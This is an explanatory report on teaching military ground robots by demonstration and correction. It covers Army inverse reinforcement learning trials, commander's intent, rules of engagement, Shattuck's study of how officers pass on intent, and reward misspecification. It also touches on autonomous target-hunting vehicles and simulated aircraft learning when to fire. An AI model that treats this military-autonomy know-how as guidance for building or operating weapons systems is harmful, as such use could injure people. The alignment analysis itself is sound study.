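# Aligning field-taught military robots with commander's intent and rules of engagement

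## Field teaching, commander's intent and rules of engagement

Soldiers can change what a robot does without writing software. They can drive it by hand while it records, take over when it errs, rate its attempts, or tell it what to do differently. Armies want robots that learn this way because soldiers meet mud, rubble and unforeseen tasks far from any engineer. Field teaching raises a problem of alignment, or getting a machine to pursue what people want from it. The robot learns from one person, but the law and the chain of command require it to serve a commander's purpose within rules that other people wrote. A short lesson at the controls may teach it little about either.

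Much of the published work comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and its university partners. In *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) describe a trial in which a person uses an Xbox controller to drive a small wheeled robot through a mock village, a training site with gravel roads and many small buildings. The driver keeps close to the walls and avoids the roads, where the robot would be easy to see. After four such drives, the robot receives a destination in another part of the village and finds its own way there, again keeping to the walls. The researchers call this "covert" traversal. They recorded the drives, retrained the robot and tested it in the last few hours of their field work. They call the driver "a human", "the operator" or "a human teammate", so the driver may not have been a soldier, although soldiers are the intended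 users.

### Ways of teaching without code

A teacher is anyone whose demonstrations, corrections, ratings or words change a robot's behaviour. A taught behaviour is one the robot learned from a teacher after it left its developer. The covert drive is an example of learning from demonstration, the family of methods in which a robot learns behaviour from examples a person performs.

A competent driver rarely gets into trouble, so their demonstrations rarely show a robot how to get out of it. Sooner or later, the robot gets into a situation that none of the examples covered. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a remedy in which the robot acts, a human takes over when it fails, and the robot is retrained with the human's actions added to its training examples. The new examples then come from the situations the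 robot handled badly, its "blind spots". Such a takeover is a correction, which is a teacher's intervention during operation, by taking control or speaking, that the robot uses to update its behaviour.

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposes teaching a robot the way an instructor teaches a student, by first demonstrating the task, then stepping in during practice, and finally rating performance once the learner has begun to master the task. Rating a drive takes less skill than demonstrating one, since people can recognise bad driving without being able to do better. But a rating also gives the robot less information, because a low score doesn't show what it should have done instead.

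Soldiers may also talk to the robots. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes robots that respond to natural language and can reply about what they observe. A separate programme at the laboratory is building tools to help soldiers work out when and why a robot has deviated from its mission plan, so they can correct it.

### Copying actions and inferring a reward

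A robot can learn from the same drive in two ways, the simpler of which is to copy the driver. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action in each situation. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) defines imitation as training a policy on the situations and actions in a demonstration so that it generalises from them. If the driver steered left whenever a wall curved left, the robot learns to do the same. It does not learn why, so it has little to guide it where the walls stop and a hedge begins.

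The alternative is to infer a reward function, a numerical score of how desirable situations are, which the robot tries to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, works backwards from the driver's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, adjusting the function until the routes it favours resemble the driver's. Wigness and colleagues took this approach because a reward function is more compact than a policy and carries over better to new places.

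A score can depend only on features, the properties of the surroundings that the robot can register. For the covert drives, these were maps of obstacles, road and grass, plus blurred copies of each map that encoded how close the nearest one was. The robot therefore learned to prefer some combinations of these features over others, but it did not learn the idea of being seen. A driver who stays near walls may want to hide from people on the road, avoid traffic or stay in radio contact with someone indoors, and four drives along the same walls would look alike in all these cases. Hiding from people on the road also fails when the observer is standing in the alley.

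The robot's calculation can include an observer if somebody adds one. Marshall (2018), a freelance technology writer who reported on the same Army project, writes that the team added a command to avoid a sniper's field of view. The robot then had to balance that command against a way of driving it had already learned, and one had to take priority. How much weight each should get is a tactical judgement.

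### Intent, rules and law

Commander's intent is a commander's short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. It is central to mission command, a doctrine in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. In current Australian doctrine, intent also includes the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), which defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state".

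That wording is useful for thinking about taught robots because a demonstration is almost entirely method. The robot observes how someone crossed the village, but it can learn the purpose of crossing and the end state the commander wanted only to the extent that they affected the route. If the route is blocked, the robot relies on its score, whereas a human subordinate can think of another way to achieve the purpose.

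Military writers disagree about how far commander's intent can apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues would like commanders to delegate to robots through intent, and to use that intent to limit what the machines may do. But the table of command principles in their chapter, which draws on an earlier assessment by Bunker (2020), lists "Yes and No" for commander's intent and "No" for mutual trust. They attribute the mixed answer on intent to context, because simple tasks connect clearly to an order, while broad missions involve implied actions that a machine may misread.

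Rules of engagement are directives from competent authority on when, where, how and against whom force may be used. Human Rights Watch (2026) defines them in essentially the same way and adds that they must always accord with the laws of war. American forces start from standing rules, which commanders then tailor to a mission, a region and a threat. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) dates the current standing rules to June 2005, and *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats them as the basic reference. According to the legal journal Just Security, the tailoring usually begins at the four-star headquarters for a region, such as US Central Command for the Middle East, which sets out the specific orders for its theatre.

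The U.S. Army and Marine Corps manual *FM 6-27* (2019) describes the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, as regulating the conduct of hostilities and the protection of war victims. For training, the manual condenses this law into ten short rules, which include fighting only enemy combatants, leaving medical personnel and facilities alone, and destroying no more than the mission requires. Some of the law's detailed requirements are more demanding than the short rules suggest. For example, when the Department of Defense announced an update to its own Law of War Manual, it cited a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

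Law limits the rules of engagement, the rules limit the order, and the order limits the soldier. Each layer may be stricter than the one above it but not looser, so rules of engagement can forbid a lawful attack for strategic reasons or to avoid escalation. The law also binds soldiers directly, since the manual requires soldiers and Marines to comply with it in all military operations, along with any further restrictions in the rules of engagement. The U.S. Army's manual of terms, *FM 1-02.1*, makes commanders at all levels responsible for keeping their soldiers within both the law and the rules.

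The *Operational Law Handbook* notes that commanders may issue rules of engagement to reinforce particular legal principles, such as the ban on destroying religious property. Suppose a commander reinforces that ban by ordering all vehicles to stay fifty metres from the village mosque. A soldier hears the order at a briefing and obeys it. The robot that learned covert driving has an obstacle map on which the mosque looks like any other building, and the mosque's walls offer good cover. Even if the teacher obeyed the order in every demonstration, the robot would have recorded only drives that happened to keep away from one obstacle.

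### Whose intent a taught behaviour carries

A field-taught robot may learn its teacher's own preferences. One driver may move covertly by creeping along walls, another by crossing open ground fast and waiting behind a shed. Teachers also pass on habits they did not invent, such as their unit's procedures. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), the researcher Craig Lennon imagines a soldier who drives a fully loaded robot across a river until the robot can repeat the crossing while still following the unit's tactical procedure for danger areas.

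The robot learns the commander's intent only if the teacher understood it and taught accordingly. Delivering a package before dawn would call for a different drive from delivering it unseen, and a teacher who guessed wrong about which the commander wanted would produce a robot that reliably performs the wrong one. The people who write rules of engagement will usually have met neither the teacher nor the robot, so their intent reaches the robot through a teacher who follows the rules or through software that enforces them.

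Engineers also shape what a robot can learn from its teacher. Wigness and colleagues chose the features for the covert behaviour by hand, including how far the blurring of each map should extend, and so decided in advance what any driver could teach. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) that engineers often tune conventional navigation systems on "a single person's intuition". Stone and colleagues offered demonstration as a way to spread that influence among many users, though at the time they had not yet used soldiers as drivers. Unlike a teacher's choices, an engineer's persist when the teacher changes, and a new teacher may not know about them.

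Most taught behaviours will mix several of these intents, and it is hard to tell from the finished behaviour which part came from whom. For any taught behaviour, it is therefore worth asking whose intent the robot learned, what the robot could not represent, and who could have checked what it learned.

Finding out whose intent the robot learned means tracing its behaviour to the people who shaped it and comparing what they wanted with what the commander wanted. Close imitation of the driver does not show that the robot learned the commander's intent. Wigness and colleagues measured success by how closely the robot's route matched a human's, which is a sensible test of learning but does not establish whether the human's route was the right one.

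To find what the robot could not represent, look for distinctions that matter to the order, the rules or the law but that its features do not capture. The mosque is one example. More demonstrations will not help, because the robot has no feature for representing the distinction. Someone has to add a feature or write a rule. The rule can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the sequence and timing of events, such as "never enter the crossing until the far bank is clear".

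Only someone with both access to a taught behaviour and the knowledge to judge it could have checked it. The teacher sees the robot drive but may not know the law, and a legal adviser may never see it drive. A runtime monitor, software that checks a robot's actions against stated rules while it operates, catches only violations of rules that someone thought to state. A weapons review, a legal examination of whether a new weapon or way of using one would be unlawful, normally takes place before soldiers have taught the system anything new. An audit that uses records and tests to check a taught behaviour against orders, rules of engagement and law could fill the gap if someone kept the records. But the convenience of field teaching works against such audits. Lennon looked forward to robots that learn and carry out new behaviours in operations without coming home to be checked.

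### Movement, procedures and weapons

The published work on field teaching concerns movement and procedures, not the firing of weapons. Wigness and colleagues state that the skills their robot learned "are limited to navigational behaviors". This still appears to be true of published work in late 2026, although armed forces may have classified work on teaching robots to fire weapons.

The closest recent developments lack either a soldier teaching the robot or a field setting. On 15 October 2026, four experimental vehicles from RACER, an off-road driving programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), hunted for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One climbed a hill and stopped when it spotted a possible target, two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike followed. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*,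 report that a human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone, but they do not mention soldiers teaching the vehicles.

In some air-combat research, simulated aircraft learn when to fire. In *BVR Sim* (2026), the aircraft chooses at each step whether to shoot, while the simulator's logic picks the target and the weapon. It learns through reinforcement learning in the simulator, without lessons from a pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a plan to imitate real pilots and the hope of making recordings of crewed F-16 flights more widely available for that purpose.

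Movement can cause harm even when no weapon fires. At Fort Knox, the vehicle's route and stopping point helped determine what the operator could see before deciding on a strike. If a soldier had taught the vehicle where to go and when to halt, that soldier's habits would have influenced the decision even if the soldier had no control over the weapon.

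## How well people pass on intent: a test in four US Army battalions

Knowing how well human subordinates serve a commander's intent helps in judging how well a taught robot does. Armies have relied on intent for more than a century, and in the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, later of the US Military Academy, measured how often commanders successfully conveyed it to their subordinates.

### What the doctrine asks for

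*Mission Command* (2019) is the US Army's main manual on the subject. An unofficial draft guide by the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), part of the Army's command for Europe and Africa, still listed the 2019 edition in March 2026. The manual traces mission command to Prussia, whose army reformed itself after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers came to believe that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff and would respond faster if they could decide for themselves. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote this approach, called *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888.

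The American definition of commander's intent covers purpose and end state but, unlike the Australian one, not method. A statement of intent may also name key tasks for the force as a whole, such as controlling a piece of ground. Commanders should write the statement themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and deliver it in person when they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

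The manual's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman free to choose how, but asked to see his plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied six days later, restating the aim and adding that Johnston must stay too busy to send troops against Grant, so Grant could tell that Sherman had understood.

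Intent is one of seven principles in the manual. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders (which specify the results and leave the method open), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Several of these describe relationships that take years to build, and the Army sometimes fails to build them. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, questioned whether the new manual could overcome the lack of trust and the aversion to risk that bureaucracy creates in units at their home bases.

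### Thirty-two decisions

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a test of four active-duty battalions, with four company commanders from each. The battalion commanders and their staffs received an order from a brigade, the next headquarters up, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed them back to their battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

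An investigator read all the orders and wrote two reports for each battalion describing events that the plan did not cover. In one, something stopped the company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander first explained what the company commanders ought to do in each case. The company commanders then read the reports and thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each decision matched the intent, and former battalion commanders watched them as neutral observers.

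The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision, to stay in place, by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the decisions matched in 11 of 32 episodes, or 34 per cent.

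In one of the failures, a company commander read the new report and decided to move the company to another position on the battlefield. There was not enough time for the move, and the enemy would have attacked the company's flank on the way. The commander may have understood what the battalion was trying to achieve but misjudged time and distance. The count does not separate this kind of error from a misunderstanding of intent. A robot could also have the right goal and fail because it misjudged how long it would take to climb a hill.

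Other failures had more to do with intent. Unsuccessful company commanders generally did not refer to the battalion commander's intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned task even when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the battalion's larger aim, and a few waited for more information before acting. Successful commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then went back to the order and the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with the companies beside them.

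The 34 per cent figure is rough. If the 32 decisions were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 per cent, and the true uncertainty is greater because each company commander supplied two decisions and each battalion commander judged eight. The standard was also strict. A decision counted as a match only if it was what the battalion commander expected, even though a different one might have served the same purpose, and the researchers' second look removed matches but added none. The figure does not measure how often officers misunderstand orders in general, because the researchers chose situations in which the written plan had stopped working, which are the situations intent is meant for.

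### Why the intent did not get through

The way commanders wrote their intent statements caused part of the trouble. Commanders at the time learned to include purpose, method and end state, and in this study the method sections were often very specific. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a path through a problem. A subordinate can follow the path until something unexpected blocks it, and then needs to know which other outcomes would be acceptable. They argue that intent should define the space of acceptable solutions and leave subordinates free to choose within it.

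They also wanted commanders to do what they called "imparting presence". A commander cannot be beside every subordinate, so subordinates have to be able to decide as the commander would in the same situation. To do that, they need to know the commander's constraints and goals, and what the commander would give up to achieve those goals. Shattuck advised commanders to explain how they reached a decision as well as what it was, so that subordinates could learn to reason similarly. Time together does not seem to be enough. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better, though 16 people are too few to rule out an effect.

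Later researchers tried to teach this kind of understanding directly. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, distinguish explicit intent, the words of the statement, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits that the commander leaves unsaid. They designed a folding card to help a leader make up a scenario, change it with "what if" questions, and discuss each answer and the reasoning behind it. In one sample scenario, unrelated to tactics, a soldier back from leave has seen a comrade's wife flirting with other men in a bar and asks the leader whether to tell the comrade. The leader can then ask what should change if several other soldiers saw it too.

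The researchers tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, some real units and others formed for the day. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers agreed more closely with their leader's than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no control group, so the improvement may partly come from practice with the questions. The researchers also tested people straight after the discussion, so we don't know whether they would still agree in the field a month later.

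### Giving the same test to a robot

The US Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) calls for robots and autonomous systems to reach units "at scale". Some of them may one day face surprises like those Shattuck wrote into his reports. Suppose the robot that learned covert driving in the mock village finds rubble blocking the lane beside the walls. It looks for the remaining route with the best score, which may take it across an open road. A corporal who knew that the platoon had to stay hidden until dawn might wait, turn back or radio for advice. Now suppose the robot meets no obstacle and arrives an hour early. The corporal could start watching the road, but the robot has no basis for deciding what to do next, because its reward function ranks routes to a destination that somebody else chose.

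The corporal has several advantages over a robot that have little to do with intelligence. The corporal knows why the platoon is crossing the village and has been schooled by the Army. The Army says shared understanding starts with common doctrine, education and professional language, which let units assembled at short notice work together. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, point out that human crews share a language and education with their commanders, while autonomous machines do not. The corporal can also ask what an order means and refuse an unlawful one. Engineers can build robots that ask questions, but a robot trained only on examples has nothing else to rely on.

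A learner can also keep its teacher's habits after further practice. Lange and colleagues describe FALCONET, a training method in which software agents first imitate a human and then practise to improve their results. Agents trained by different people still had recognisably different "quirks" after the practice. New lieutenants have quirks too, but they have also all taken the same courses.

Learned behaviour can nevertheless cope with some surprises. Lange and colleagues report another experiment, in which seven simulated vehicles patrolled a square area to detect threats. A learned policy and a hand-written one did equally well at first. When the researchers changed the attackers' tactics so that threats came from only two sides, the learned policy did significantly better. However, the vehicles' job was still to detect threats, and they did not have to work out a new one as Shattuck's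 company commanders did.

### What a robot would need to know

Holder (2017) reviewed Shattuck's results and other research in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, an Army Research Laboratory report for a project on robots that understand spoken or written language. Holder concluded that a statement of intent is not enough for people and would not be enough for robots. Soldiers would expect a robot that understood intent to show disciplined initiative, adapting its actions when the situation changed. To do that, it would need to know the purpose of its task, the constraints on the mission, the relevant parts of the plan and the positions of other people. Supplying this information could take so much of a soldier's time that the robot would no longer be worth having.

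One finding in Holder's review suggests supplying the commander's priorities first. Winner and colleagues (2007) compared intent statements that prescribed courses of action with statements that gave priorities for choosing between them, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People who received the priorities agreed more closely on what the commander wanted and adapted better. A reward function is also a set of priorities, so a robot could in principle receive the commander's priorities directly instead of inferring a teacher's from a few drives.

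Implicit intent was harder. Holder did not expect robots to use much of it in the near term and expected engineers to write the essential parts as rules. Nine years later, language models can read an order and the doctrine behind it, which would give a robot some of what a soldier learns in school, but they cannot learn from a manual what a particular commander leaves unsaid. Holder also asked whether a robot should keep what it learned with one team when it joins another. A soldier who changes units usually knows that the new commander may want things done differently, but a robot may keep applying the old commander's preferences unless someone resets or retrains it.

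### If people get it wrong too

Supporters of taught robots can reasonably argue from Shattuck's result that it would be unfair to demand perfection from a machine, since trained officers matched their commander's intent in about a third of cases. A robot might be worth using if it did somewhat better than a person, or equally well while keeping a soldier out of danger. But the result does not show that any robot meets the human standard. No published trial appears to have put a field-taught robot through a comparable test, with a commander stating in advance what it should do when the plan fails.

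Human and robot mismatches also differ in ways the argument leaves out. Sixteen company commanders made their mistakes separately, and a neighbouring commander might have noticed one in time. If an army copies one taught behaviour to forty vehicles, all forty may make the same mistake in the same situation. People who misunderstand a commander's intent also have other knowledge to guide them. An officer who misreads the purpose of an attack still knows that a hospital is off limits, whereas the robot in the village could not tell a mosque from any other building.

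Shattuck and Woods could identify the three coincidental matches because the company commanders had explained their thinking on tape. If the researchers had recorded only the decisions, those matches would have looked like successes. A test that only compares a robot's route with its teacher's would also count lucky matches as successes. The commander, who under Army doctrine can delegate authority but not responsibility, would have little warning of which matches were luck.

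Human misunderstandings are also easier to repair. The battalion commanders in the study saw where others had misunderstood their intent and could talk it over with them. One explanation, such as "I care more about keeping the road open than about holding the hill", can change what an officer does in many situations that nobody has mentioned. A robot that learns only from demonstration drives has to infer the same priority from new ones.

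## Teaching a robot to drive by example: the Army and Carnegie Mellon trials

The method behind the covert drives started as a way to predict where pedestrians would walk. In *Follow my robot*, Baker interviews two of the researchers, Maggie Wigness and John Rogers of the Army Research Laboratory. They had mostly taught robots which types of ground were passable. Luis Navarro-Serment was using the pedestrian technique at Carnegie Mellon University, and they saw that it could also teach a robot which passable ground to prefer. Engineers had usually set these preferences by hand, which Rogers says "turns out to be very difficult". The three began working together in early 2017, and Wigness and colleagues presented their first results at a robotics conference in May 2018. Their longer paper adds a trial with danger zones and another in which a person teaches the robot during a run.

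### From camera and laser to a map

The robot carries cameras and a laser scanner that finds obstacles. Image-recognition software labels each pixel in the pictures as road, grass or some other class. The mapping software divides the ground, which it assumes is flat, into a grid and finds where each square appears in each picture. Each square gets the most common label among its pixels across all the pictures, so close-up pictures count for more because the square fills more of them. The software produces one yes-or-no map for each feature, and a square can be road or grass but not both.

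With these maps alone, the robot could learn to prefer roads but not the edges of roads, so it also needs the blurred copies. For the covert behaviour, Wigness and colleagues added two blurred copies of each of the three maps, plus a constant that is the same everywhere. The robot therefore had to learn ten weights, one for each of the nine maps and one for the constant, from four drives.

### From drives to weights

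The reward for a square is a weighted sum of its features:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀

Each φ is the value of one feature in that square, and each θ is the weight the robot has to learn for that feature. A positive weight makes the robot favor squares with the feature, and a negative weight makes it avoid them. The reward for a route is the sum of the rewards for its squares.

The next step turns rewards into probabilities. The model assumes that a driver usually picks good routes but sometimes picks slightly worse ones:

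P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route with a reward one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

To fit the weights, the software starts with random values between −5 and 5. It adds up how much of each feature the human's routes contain and compares these counts with those expected from a driver who followed the current weights. If the human's routes contain more near-wall squares than expected, it raises the weight for being near a wall, and if they contain less road, it lowers the weight for road. It keeps adjusting until the counts match as closely as possible. To drive somewhere new, the robot scores the map with the finished weights and looks for the route with the highest total.

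The Army researchers chose maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning because it can work with few examples. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the method to model taxi drivers and described it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many probability distributions over routes would match the same feature counts, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match. They tested it on GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Its predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

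The method also guarantees that if the robot's feature counts match the driver's, the robot does as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if it has the weights wrong. This is because a route's reward depends only on its feature counts, so equal counts earn equal rewards. But the guarantee holds only if everything the driver cares about can be expressed as a weighted sum of the robot's features. A robot that counts only wall, road and grass would score two routes with the same amounts of each equally, even if one is in full view of a window and the other is hidden from it.

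### Three behaviours

At each test site, the researchers compared the robot's path with one that a human had just driven. They averaged the distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on the human's. They did the same for a standard planner, which used only the laser's obstacle data and nothing from the demonstrations. The human's drive also filled in the robot's map of the ground it was about to cross. On a real mission, some other vehicle, perhaps a drone, would have to map the ground first.

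| Behaviour and test site | Demonstrations | Learned planner, mean distance from human's path | Standard planner, mean distance from human's path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road edge, training area | 6 | 3.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Road edge, village, P to Q | 6 | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| Road edge, village, B to I | 6 | 4.2 m | 3.2 m |
| Covert, village, P to Q | 4 | 1.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Danger zones, village, Q to U | 12 | 1.68 m | 1.70 m |
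| Danger zones, village, B to V | 12 | 0.78 m | 1.05 m |
| Danger zones, village, C to V | 12 | 1.10 m | 1.26 m |

The first behaviour was to stay on the road but close to the grass, out of the way of larger vehicles. The six demonstrations came from a road junction in a wooded area, and the researchers tested the robot at nine sites in the village, which it had not seen in training. At eight of them, the learned planner stayed closer to the human's path than the other planner did, by between 0.4 and 2.5 metres. The GPS receiver could be off by two or three metres near buildings, so although the researchers corrected for the error at the start of each path, a half-metre gap at one site is weak evidence. The consistency across sites is better evidence, because if the two planners were equally good, the learned one would stay closer at eight or more of the nine sites only about 2 per cent of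 the time.

At the ninth site, B to I, the robot left the road. The researchers suspect that the road was too narrow and had too little grass beside it. The driver had wanted the robot to stay out of traffic, but the robot had learned to look for road with grass nearby, which led to the same driving in the wooded training area.

The covert behaviour produced the largest gap, 1.4 metres against 5.2, but only at one site. Part of the gap arises because the standard planner tends to keep well away from obstacles, so it will always be far from a driver who hugs the walls. The result is good evidence that the robot learned to drive near buildings after four examples. The trial had no observer, so it doesn't show whether the robot was hard to see. The audit later in this report covers how to test that.

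The researchers marked danger zones on the robot's map as if scouts had reported possible explosive devices there. The zones were circles two to three metres in radius, added to the map as a new feature. The driver followed the road edge and swerved around the circles. The researchers also replaced GPS with a surveying instrument that tracked the robot more accurately. The robot learned to go around the zones, but it scored barely better than the standard planner.

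The difference is small even though the standard planner had no information about the zones and on one run drove straight into one. This is because the measure is an average over the whole route, which a few metres inside a zone hardly change. Suppose a human swerves three metres to avoid a bomb, over a ten-metre stretch of a hundred-metre route. A robot that drives over the bomb but matches the human everywhere else has an average error of at most 0.3 metres. A robot that avoids the bomb by passing on the other side could score worse. The researchers said the comparison was not meant to show that their planner was better, and they relied on plots of the paths to show that the robot had avoided the zones. For a rule such as "keep out of this circle", counting entries would be more informative than averaging distance.

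### Teaching during a run

In the live-teaching trial, a person can take control by squeezing the left trigger of the game controller. Squeezing both triggers also records the drive as a training example. When the person lets go, the robot retrains for at most 30 seconds on all its examples so far, starting from its current weights, and then resumes driving.

The robot began with random weights, and the person demonstrated driving along the road edge three times. When told to go somewhere by itself, the robot planned a route over the grass. After a fourth demonstration, it followed the road edge correctly.

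Next, the researchers marked danger zones on the robot's map, and the robot planned a route straight through one. The person took over twice more to show it how to drive around the zones, and after that it avoided them.

Marking the danger zones was not enough because the first four lessons had none. Neither the human's routes nor the routes the robot expected crossed a danger zone. With no difference to correct, the fitting process leaves the weight for danger at its starting value. If that value is random, it could even be positive, which would attract the robot to the zones. A soldier who sees a circle labelled "mines" needs no demonstration, but with this method somebody has to show the robot what the circle means or set the weight by hand.

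Teaching a robot quickly is clearly useful to the military. Rogers tells Baker that a soldier could correct a robot after a flood had changed the ground, and that compatible robots could learn from one another's retraining. He adds that some lessons should stay with a particular operator or with a unit that has an unusual mission.

### The driver sets the standard

In all of these trials, the researchers treated the human driver as correct. Their mathematics assumed that the driver acted optimally, and they defined "optimal" as the behaviour the operator wants the robot to learn. No commander issued an order, and no one checked the driver's route against a mission or a set of rules.

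A commander could still have some influence by choosing between behaviours. Brady (2018), in *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*, reports the researchers' idea that the robot would switch to the learned behaviour best suited to its task. She writes that the covert behaviour uses buildings as cover. A platoon leader who picks "covert" from a menu would probably expect the robot to hide from the enemy, but the weights only make it drive near obstacles and away from roads.

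The label could be even more misleading on another vehicle. Brady also reports that the researchers wanted to transfer learned behaviours to larger machines. Wigness expected the new viewpoints and different handling to cause difficulties. The larger size also creates a tactical difficulty, because a garden wall that hides a small robot may not hide the top half of a combat vehicle.

### Two explanations for the same drives

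Suppose a training site offers two routes, each four squares long. One runs along a wall and the other down a road. The driver nearly always takes the wall. A robot could explain this in two ways:

- A wall-seeking reward gives one point for each square beside a wall and ignores roads.
- A road-avoiding reward takes away one point for each square of road and ignores walls.

At the new site, the robot has to choose between a paved lane with houses along it and an open field.

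| Route | Squares beside a wall | Squares of road | Wall-seeking reward | Road-avoiding reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training site: along the wall | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Training site: down the road | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| New site: lane between houses | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| New site: open field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the training site, both rewards score the wall four points higher than the road. By the formula above, the driver will therefore choose the wall 98 per cent of the time under either reward, and no number of further demonstrations at this site could distinguish them. At the new site, the wall-seeking robot takes the lane and the road-avoiding robot takes the field, each 98 per cent of the time. If the driver's purpose was to hide, the road-avoiding robot may fail at it by crossing the field in full view.

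The reward the robot learns can depend on its random starting weights. Every training route here has four squares that are either wall or road, so whenever the fitting process raises the wall weight, it lowers the road weight by the same amount, and their sum never changes. At the new site, the lane scores four times that sum and the field scores zero. The starting weights therefore determine which one the robot chooses before the driver demonstrates anything. The real village had more varied ground, which would resolve some ambiguities of this kind, but with four drives and ten weights, others could remain. Retraining the robot several times from different starting weights would help to find them.

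Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and call recovering a driver's exact weights "ill-posed". A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any demonstration optimal because no route is better than another. Maximum entropy determines which distribution over routes to use at the training site, but several sets of weights may produce that distribution.

Complete knowledge of a driver's behaviour would leave some ambiguity too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a proof that behaviour alone can identify a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Such a potential assigns each place a number, which is added to the robot's reward on arrival and subtracted on leaving. Along a route these numbers cancel out except at the two ends, so they never affect which route is best, and no record of driving can reveal them. This ambiguity is harmless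 as long as the robot's surroundings work as before. The choice between the lane and the field is more worrying because it changes what the robot does.

A short instruction from the teacher can settle some of these questions. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. They used a language model to work out from an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", which parts of the scene mattered, then trained the reward function to ignore the rest. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier ways of combining demonstrations with language. For the covert drives, the instruction "stay where people on the road can't see you" would have given the robot information it couldn't get from four routes, provided it had a way to represent being seen.

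Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look at how consistent the demonstrations are, because people tend to be consistent about what they are attending to. If someone always keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot explains that it is unsure about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people who heard such explanations gave more informative demonstrations. The consistency test is less useful when a feature stays constant by accident. If every covert drive happened to stay ten metres from the mosque, the driver would seem to be keeping that distance deliberately, even if they had never noticed the building.

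### When the feature is missing

A robot can only ask about a feature it already has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives a simple example of what happens when a feature is missing. A woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to keep further away from her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table. Her push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

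The same could happen in the village. Suppose a soldier sees the robot creeping along the wall of the mosque and, following an order to stay away from the building, takes the controls and drives it out onto the road. The robot has no feature for mosques. The new example contains more road and fewer walls than it predicted, so it raises the weight for road and lowers the weight for walls. The soldier's correct intervention would therefore make the robot a little less covert everywhere and no better at avoiding mosques.

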